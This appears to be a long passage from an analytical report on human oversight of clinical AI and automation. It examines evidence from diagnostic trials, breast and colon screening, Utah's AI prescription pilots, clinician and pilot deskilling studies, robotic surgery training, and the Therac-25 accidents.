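This is weaker evidence against human oversight than it first appears. The physicians chose what to ask GPT-4 rather than being given its finished answer to approve or correct, so a physician who asked a narrow question would never have seen the answer that scored 92%. *From Tool to Teammate*, which describes a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration with clinicians, starts from the explanation that physicians lacked skill and experience in prompting the model. Overconfidence is another possible cause, but *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the trial did not identify it as one. The difference matters for oversight because a better interface could fix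 poor questions but would not stop an overconfident physician from rejecting a right answer.

Physicians gained more when the task was to choose a treatment. *Calibrated Reliance* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. That gain is relative to physicians without the model, so it is not evidence that physicians with GPT-4 do better than GPT-4 alone.

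Later models are considerably more capable, and the evidence has not kept up. Sánchez's review, which covers peer-reviewed work up to August 2026, includes only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, Goh's. Agarwal and colleagues' estimate for the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol suggests a loss when people make every decision with its help, but it is a prediction, and it concerns laypeople judging statements. It is therefore uncertain, even for written cases, how much a physician improves or worsens a current model's performance.

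AI can help clinicians a great deal in reading medical images. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment in which Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to assess 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. Errors fell from 128 to 36 per 1,000 decisions, and automation bias accounted for about 16 of the 36. The standard deviation of the clinicians' accuracy also fell, from 13.1 to 1.9 points, possibly because strong and weak readers both mostly adopted the program's answer. If so, their accuracy with AI is little evidence of how well they can check the program.

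### Screening real patients

The machine's contribution often cannot be separated from the clinician's. During a colonoscopy, software can mark suspicious growths on the screen, but a person has to steer the camera to them. Trials therefore compare doctors with and without the software. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth. Sánchez cites two trials in which the software raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. Neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer of them developed cancer.

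Breast screening comes closer to testing whether human judgement is still needed, because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by software called Transpara, which scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. In the software group, only one radiologist read most examinations. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, those that scored 1 to 9 had one reader and those that scored 10 had two. The radiologists could also use the software's output as they read.

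The number of human readings fell by 44.2%. If every reading counts equally, this means only about 12% of the examinations had a second human reader.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
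| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The second row matters most for safety because it gives the rate of interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds and which screening failed to catch in time. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%. MASAI's investigators set out to show that the rate with AI was not unacceptably worse, and they succeeded.

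AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next round. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have caused symptoms in that interval. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have harmed the woman, which is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were less often invasive in the AI group (75 against 89), which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

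MASAI shows that one radiologist with this software can replace two without it for most women. It does not show that the software can work without a radiologist, because one looked at every image. *Performance across different versions* gives some idea of what would happen if none did. In a separate set of past examinations, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. A programme that cleared every woman with a lower score, without a human reading, would have missed the other 12.9%. It could miss fewer by clearing only the women with the lowest scores, but this would save less work.

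A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening. For interval cancers, which people had not found at screening, the share stayed almost the same, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The upgrade therefore improved detection only of cancers that people also found. Some interval cancers grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at screening, but the result still fits the premise that a machine's remaining errors increasingly overlap with human ones.

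ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, kept both radiologists and added the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the software's results. If its score was high enough, the examination went to a meeting for discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. The study found this better than conventional reading. The software could only add suspicions, so it could not lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer she had seen, as the tool in the Nottingham experiment may have done. Two radiologists still had to read every image.

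### Tasks with no live human check

For a few tasks, designers have removed the clinician's judgement altogether. The oldest familiar example is the automated external defibrillator, found in airports and sports halls. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device analyses the heart's rhythm. It advises a shock only for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and for certain very fast rhythms. On most models the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock, while fully automatic models deliver it after a warning. The bystander has to recognise that the person is unresponsive and make sure nobody is touching them, but does not interpret the rhythm.

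Manufacturers were able to replace the live check with advance testing on large collections of recorded heart rhythms because the defibrillator makes a single decision from a single signal. In the Public Access Defibrillation Trial (2004), twice as many people survived a cardiac arrest at sites where volunteers had defibrillators and resuscitation training as at sites where volunteers had only the training. The trial did not compare the device with a cardiologist. A cardiologist would usually arrive too late, so requiring a cardiologist's judgement would cause more deaths than it prevented.

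Retinal screening allows more time, but the task is almost as narrow. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. An autonomous program examines photographs of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which the program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. These results met the targets the FDA had agreed in advance, and no specialist read the photographs at the time.

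Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease. At those rates, the program refers 174 of them and misses 26. It also refers 74 of the 800 who do not have it. A specialist then examines everyone the program refers and can correct the 74 false alarms, but nobody examines the 26 it missed. The next routine screening can catch their disease in time only if it progresses slowly and they come back. The trial measured how accurately the program detected disease, not how many patients kept their sight.

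### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI on a broader judgement, whether to renew a prescription. In January 2026 the state waived some of its rules so that the company Doctronic could use an AI chatbot for this. The chatbot verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in health, and either recommends renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The chatbot may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

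Doctors still check the programme's prescriptions, although headlines described it as autonomous from the start. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), physicians were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before full automation. ABC News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (July 2026) that the company expected to make that change soon. In October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

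Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

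At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would approve about 655 and question 65, and the second would side with the AI on about 43 of the 65. If the second physician was right each time, two-thirds of the first one's objections were wrongful overrides. That may be acceptable, because asking for a blood test delays a prescription, while renewing the wrong drug can put someone in hospital.

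The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the second review could only raise it. Physicians re-examined only the renewals that the first reviewer had questioned, so any errors in those she and the AI had both approved stayed hidden. The second physician also judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, neither physician would know of it. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

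The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor. Physicians judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save patients trouble, but it would probably also let through some renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. If the AI wrongly renewed 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions, a 10% sample would contain about two of them. Reviewers could spot a recurring fault and correct it for later patients, but the other roughly 18 people would get their drugs with no human check. This replaces real-time oversight with systemic oversight, which makes more sense for a drug that does harm slowly than for one that can cause a dangerous reaction in days.

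Little is known about what happened to patients. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In its own analyses, which it gave to the office, Doctronic rated no disagreement between its AI and physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. These findings all come from the phase in which a practitioner authorised every renewal, so they do not show how safe the AI would be without that authorisation.

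In a second Utah programme, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments since October 2026, using photographs of the patient's face and a medical history. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the plan is for a physician to review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, and those for the next 400 in weekly batches after they are sent. After that, she is to check at least 10% each month.

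If she found no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. This may be acceptable for acne, because the app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most common side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. For heart drugs, 100 cases without a serious error would be a poor reason to stop checking. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar move from reviewing prescriptions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards for August AI, another company that will refill prescriptions for long-term conditions.

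### Who chose and prepared the cases

Scores for the machine alone may overstate its ability, because people chose and prepared the cases. In a written case, a clinician has already taken the history, examined the patient, chosen which findings to mention and put them in order. The machine only has to draw the conclusion. It may also have seen the case in its training data. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* reports that GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones. The same paper cites a pooled analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI models were right 52.1% of the time and expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate.

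Those models are now old, so the 52.1% is a poor guide to current systems, but newer models may have been trained on even more of the published cases. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which used picture cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, accepts that GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them. But GPT-4 made frequent errors, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the answers.

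The point about how the cases were prepared is harder to answer, but it supports human oversight less than it seems to. The physicians in these trials received the same tidy case as the machine, so the comparison of their conclusions was fair. The trials did not test the skill of getting the facts from a frightened or confused patient. That is a strong reason to keep clinicians at the bedside, but a much weaker reason to have someone approve the machine's conclusion from the same written record, as many oversight proposals would in effect do. Overseers may know something the record lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, if they have met the patient, but not if they only work through a queue of finished reports.

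The objection is weaker against trials that take patients as they come. MASAI enrolled women who attended ordinary screening, and the retinal program examined the eyes of 900 people. Even these trials relied on some human preparation, since someone had to position the breast or focus the camera. The test of Utah's chatbot is harder in this respect because the chatbot collects the history itself, so its results will depend on whether patients understand its questions and answer them truthfully.

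### The missing trial in surgery

No published trial appears to have compared a surgeon, an autonomous robot and a robot supervised by a surgeon in patients. The robots described earlier either worked under supervision or operated on animals and organs outside the body. An ethics committee could hardly approve unsupervised robotic surgery on patients until the robot had an excellent record, which it can build in patients only under supervision.

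The closest surgical evidence concerns planning. *Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a crossover study in which ten chest surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without software that builds a three-dimensional model of the lung. With the software, they made 35% fewer errors in choosing the operation. In a separate analysis of patients who had a segment of lung removed, surgeons carried out the planned operation in 97.3% of cases with AI-assisted planning and 80.0% with ordinary two-dimensional scans, but results during and after surgery were otherwise largely the same. Neither study tested the software without a surgeon.

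In surgery, it is also harder than in diagnosis to learn how the machine would have done alone. When a radiologist overrules a program, its answer stays on file, and a biopsy can later show which of them was right. Researchers can therefore assess the program alone even if a person made every decision. When a surgeon stops a robot, nobody sees what it would have done next. It might have cut the wrong duct, or it might have corrected itself a second later, as SRT-H often did. A hospital could not tell from a count of her interventions how many were mistaken. To find out, engineers would have to record the robot's state when she stepped in and let it continue from there in a simulator that accurately reproduced the patient's tissue.

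## Field studies of skill and training after automation

Nearly all the clinicians in these comparisons had learned their work before the machine arrived. The results can't show how well the same people would do after years of using it, or how well younger clinicians who had never worked without it would do. To find out, researchers have to follow practitioners in their own workplaces for months or years. Few have done so, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the best-known attempt.

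### Four Polish colonoscopy centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres installed a program that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the program switched on or off automatically according to the date, and the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared roughly three months before the installation with three months after it. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the installation, while the doctors were getting used to the program.

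The 19 endoscopists were not beginners. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

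The more dangerous findings did not become rarer. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy both before and after the installation, and the number of cancers they found went from six to eight, but these numbers are too small to rule out a real change.

The last row of the table is puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same program raised the detection rate by about 20% in relative terms. If the Polish doctors had kept their old skill and added the program's help, they should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients on AI days. They found adenomas in only 25.3%, fewer than they had found without the program a few months earlier. Over AI days and ordinary days together, the centres' rate after the installation was 24.0%, 4.5 points lower than before.

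One explanation is that the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. If the program raised detection by its usual fifth, a rate of 25.3% with AI implies that the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of the same patients without it. Their actual rate without AI was slightly higher than that. So the figures are roughly what one would expect if the program worked as well as usual, the doctors were as skilled as before, and fewer patients had adenomas.

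But the results also fit a decline in how carefully the doctors examined everyone. The program can mark only what the camera shows, so a doctor who withdraws the endoscope faster or looks behind fewer folds of the bowel will miss adenomas whether or not the program is on. Withdrawal times would have helped to separate these explanations, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on them. The average number of adenomas in patients who had at least one hardly changed (1.91 before and 1.92 after). A less careful search should have lowered this number too, so its stability is weak evidence against the second explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter.

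### Patients, workload and habits

Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group also contained more men and more sedated patients, both of which would normally raise the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it. The statistical analysis adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from those 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks the two groups probably still differed in ways the adjustment missed. She also finds it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients who were examined without AI.

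Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. That freed appointments for people waiting for diagnostic examinations, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time per patient. This is possible, but some of the extra examinations filled empty screening slots, so the doctors' total workload may not have risen nearly as much. The change in the mix of patients seems the more serious problem.

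Osmani's other objection is harder to answer. He doubted that a clinician with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether the doctors had just changed their habits. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk conceded to Science in Poland that the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or carried out the examination differently. The team also did not test whether the decline was reversible. Doctors who had lost a skill would need retraining, but a week of reminders might be enough to correct a changed habit.

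The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The men's decline alone could easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason for AI to affect women more, so their higher starting rate is the more likely explanation. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest declines. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may explain why the best groups declined most. It is a weaker explanation for the fall in the overall average, because the centres were not chosen for unusually good initial results.

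### The letters and the reply

The journal printed several responses in December 2025, including a letter by Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the study. They described the change as skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argued, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They regarded this as harmless unless an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but it fits the Polish figures badly. If doctors had used their spare attention to expose more of the bowel, they should have found more adenomas on AI days than they used to, but they found fewer.

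Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on, and inferred that doctors had begun to look for the program's marks instead of polyps. They also noted that the Polish detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the decline might be larger for those lesions, which are harder to spot. They were much more cautious than most of the headlines, calling their work hypothesis-generating and saying that trials are now needed to determine whether the effect is real.

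In Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, Mori suggests that doctors in the comparison groups of earlier randomised trials may have performed below their normal standard because they were using AI on other patients. If so, the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI. In Poland, a researcher who compared only AI days with ordinary days after the installation would have reported a gain of 2.9 points, although both rates were lower than the rate before it. That gain could also be due to chance. Zhou replies that nobody can judge Mori's explanation without checking whether the comparison doctors in each trial had used AI. At her own hospital, a three-month trial of a different program found no benefit, with detection rates of 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without.

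### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a follow-up came from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

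| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI raised detection only among the inexperienced doctors, and only while it was running. Pedersen and colleagues had expected it to help both groups and the improvement to last. The inexperienced doctors' detection rate seems to have stayed fairly high in the third phase mainly because those who were better at finding polyps did most of the examinations. Once the analysis accounted for who did each examination, the group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start.

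There was no clear loss either. Among the experienced doctors, the odds after AI were 0.93 times those before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so even this study can't rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. It also left out polyps under 5 mm. If the Polish doctors mostly missed more small adenomas, as their steady detection rate for advanced ones suggests, a similar decline in Norway could have gone unrecorded.

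The two studies may not conflict. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling might wear off after doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on a program that did not improve their results.

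*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre in Japan for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline. Those with higher adenoma detection rates beforehand, of at least 25%, improved, while the others stayed about the same. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

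An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that AI does not deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all the endoscopists in that study were experienced. Over three years, doctors could have improved for reasons other than AI, and this ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI.

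Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that in the same data, doctors working without AI had found more large adenomas, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. They suggested that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the counts were small, 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, large enough for a doctor to see without software. The team therefore thinks the patients differed. That is plausible, but it would mean the matching did not make the two groups alike, which also weakens the reassuring comparison.

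Trainees may respond differently from either group of established doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had learned with AI later scored better on quality measures than conventionally trained colleagues. Only six endoscopists took part, so one or two talented people could account for the result.

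Sánchez reviewed the literature and found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. That study is a good reason to look for the effect elsewhere, but two larger studies found no decline. Taken together, the three studies suggest that a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is doubtful, and that a temporary change in how they search is somewhat more likely.

### Surgeons who never got the practice

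A surgeon who never learned to operate without the machine has no earlier skill to recover, unlike an endoscopist who has become careless and can go back to searching as she used to. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, described how this happens to surgeons in *Shadow Learning* (2019). He spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five sites, and also held interviews about training at 13 leading US teaching hospitals.

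Beane found that the approved way of learning surgery, by taking a steadily larger part in real operations, worked well in open surgery and badly in robotic surgery. In open surgery, the resident gets practice because the attending surgeon can't easily work without her. She holds tissue aside, clears blood and ties knots while he cuts, and as she improves he gives her larger parts of the operation. On a teleoperated robot, one person at a console moves the camera and all the main instruments, so the attending can do nearly everything himself. The resident watches a screen or stands beside the patient changing instruments. To let her operate, he has to give up the controls altogether, which slows the operation while the patient is under anaesthetic.

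A minority of residents became competent anyway, by methods that professional norms discouraged but nobody punished. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They practised on simulators and studied recordings of operations for far longer than their programmes expected. They also sought out cases where they could struggle at the edge of their ability with less supervision than policy required. Beane called this combination "shadow learning". It produced some good robotic surgeons, but too few, and their skills were narrow. Struggling with so little supervision must also have exposed some patients to risks that a proper training scheme would have avoided.

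An ethnography like this can explain why residents were not learning, but it can't measure the proportion of surgeons who finished training without adequate skill or show what happened to their patients. Hospitals have since bought second consoles, which let an attending and a resident pass control back and forth. This removes part of the obstacle, but the attending still doesn't need the resident's help to operate and can take back the instruments the moment the resident hesitates.

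The robots that Beane watched had almost no autonomy, yet the design of the console alone took work away from trainees. Robots that sew or clip on their own, like STAR and SRT-H, would take away more, because these are among the first tasks an attending can give a junior surgeon.

Trainees are getting less practice at open surgery, as Bingmer and colleagues showed from US residents' case logs in *Decline of open surgical experience for general surgery residents* (2020). Keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments started the decline long before robots were common, but robots are now extending the decline to more operations. In *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures* (2020), Sheetz and colleagues found that the share of common general surgery operations done with robots at 73 Michigan hospitals rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018.

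Open surgery remains the fallback when a robotic operation goes wrong. In ROLARR, a randomised trial in rectal cancer that Jayne and colleagues published in 2017, surgeons converted to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of conventional keyhole ones. The difference could be due to chance. At the robotic rate, a surgeon who does 40 such operations a year would convert about three times. Those patients are likely to be among the surgeon's most difficult, with heavy scarring, obesity or bleeding.

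An emergency conversion to open surgery also takes time. The surgeon at the console is not sterile, so she has to scrub and put on a gown while the team withdraws the instruments and moves the robot away. Somebody at the table has to control the bleeding until she arrives. If that person is a resident who has spent most of her training watching a screen, the patient depends on two people who may both have little experience of open surgery.

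No published study appears to have tested directly whether surgeons who trained mainly on robots convert to open surgery less safely than those who learned open surgery first. Routine hospital figures are not enough to settle the question. A low conversion rate may mean that the robot works well, or that the surgeon avoids opening the patient because she is unsure of herself. Patients do worse after a conversion, but they were often already in trouble. The fall in surgeons' open experience is well established, and it is reasonable to fear that it harms patients in emergencies, but that harm has not been measured well.

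### What pilots forget

Aviation researchers have had longer to look for this kind of loss, because airline pilots have flown mostly with automatic systems for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much of the automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

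The pilots' manual skills held up better than many people had feared. Even those who said they seldom practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some lost track of the aircraft's position without the map display. Pilots also had trouble deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered most while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

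Casner and colleagues studied only sixteen pilots and had no record of how well they had flown before they got used to automation. The link with mind-wandering could also run either way, since pilots who never understood navigation well might drift off more easily. But the results agree with those of Arthur and colleagues, who pooled 53 articles on skill decay in 1998 and found that people lost physical skills more slowly than cognitive ones. The loss grew with the time since people had last practised, and was large after more than a year.

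Hand-flying skill can also decline without practice. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice mattered more than time since flying school. Accident investigators have blamed weak manual flying for some crashes, but flying a precise approach in a simulator is a different test from recovering from an emergency.

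Losing cognitive skills is more serious for oversight than losing manual ones. A surgeon supervising a robot has to know where she is in the anatomy, what should happen next, and whether the image on the screen makes sense. These tasks are fairly similar to the ones the pilots found hardest. If surgeons are like pilots, one who has supervised for several years may still tie a knot quickly but be slow to notice that the robot is working on the wrong duct. A hospital that tested only her manual skills would wrongly judge her ready to take over.

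### Learning to program with AI

Researchers can run cleaner experiments on programmers than on surgeons, because they can randomly assign who learns with a machine. Shen and Tamkin did this at the AI company Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without help.

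The developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program does not work. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some of its members spent a long time composing questions to the assistant, and this difference could be due to chance.

How developers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who let it write everything learned least. Those who asked it to explain its code, or asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, scored about as well as the group without AI. (The 17-point gap is between the whole AI group and the group without AI. Centrum.cz wrongly reports it as the gap between passive users of AI and developers who worked without it.) But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations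 may already have been more curious or more able. Telling everyone to ask for explanations might therefore raise scores by less than the difference seen here.

The quiz came straight after a single short session, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up over a month of real work. The result still matters for oversight, because the AI group fell furthest behind on debugging, which is how a programmer catches a machine's mistakes. Because participants were randomly assigned, the study is also stronger evidence than any of the colonoscopy studies that the machine caused the difference, though only for beginners at one task. Like Beane's residents, many in the AI group finished the work without doing the part that would have taught them.

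### If the machine is always available

Robert Wachter, head of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the big question about deskilling will be whether it matters. He told Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, that medicine has given up many skills without harm. For example, nobody minds that most doctors today would struggle to examine a heart and lungs with 18th-century methods, without a stethoscope.

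In colonoscopy, the benefit of AI may outweigh the loss of unaided skill, even allowing for outages. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose this figure is right, unaided detection falls by 6 points, and the program is unavailable for 1% of examinations. Out of 1,000 patients, 990 would be examined with AI, and doctors would find an adenoma in about 80 more of them. Among the other ten, the loss of skill would lead to less than one additional missed case on average. The program would have to be unavailable for more than half of all examinations before the loss outweighed the gain. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, raised the possibility of cyberattacks in the Science Media Centre's collection of comments. An attack could disable a hospital's systems for weeks, but that would affect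 only a small share of the examinations done over a decade.

This calculation assumes that AI gives its full benefit to a doctor whose own search has become worse, but in Poland it apparently did not. The centres did not use the program in 47% of the later examinations. Under the calculation's assumptions, detection across all patients should have risen by about 1.5 percentage points, but it fell by 4.5. If a change in the patients does not explain this, the doctors had become worse at the part of the work that the program can't do, and even a program that never failed would not make up for that.

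Wachter's stethoscope also differs from AI in that it doesn't make a diagnosis that somebody has to check. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote the commentary published with the Polish study, told Rosenbluth that AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance changes as the world around it changes. To notice such a change, a person has to be able to see what the program missed.

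The harm from a doctor's loss of skill depends on how good the program is. Suppose the program marks 90% of the adenomas that appear on the screen, and the doctor used to find 70% of the rest. Together they would miss 30 out of 1,000 adenomas. If her unaided detection rate falls by a fifth, to 56%, they would miss 44. With a program that marks 99%, the same decline would raise the number missed from 3 to between 4 and 5. Her loss of skill therefore matters less when the program is better, as long as it keeps working that well. It matters most if the program becomes less accurate after a new camera or an update, because a doctor who has relied on it for years will find it harder to notice.

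Surgeons can't always rely on the robot, even on an ordinary day. They abandon some robotic operations because the robot can't deal with what they have found, so the need for manual skill arises with the hardest patients rather than at random. A loss of skill that would be tolerable in an endoscopist could kill a surgical patient. It also takes longer to correct. A hospital can switch off a polyp detector for a week to see how its doctors manage, but it can't give a surgeon the several hundred open operations she missed in training.

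## Accident investigations and incident reports

The Polish colonoscopy study could show that a group of doctors found fewer growths than before, but not what went wrong with any one patient. Accident investigators start from a single injury or crash and reconstruct what failed, what the person in charge could see and how long she had to act. A reader can often work out from this which of the five conditions of an effective check was missing: information, judgement, time, the power to intervene or a reason to use it.

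### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It treated shallow tumours with electrons, or converted the electrons into X-rays to reach deeper ones. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

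On the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the filter, it could burn deep into the patient's body. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors and estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

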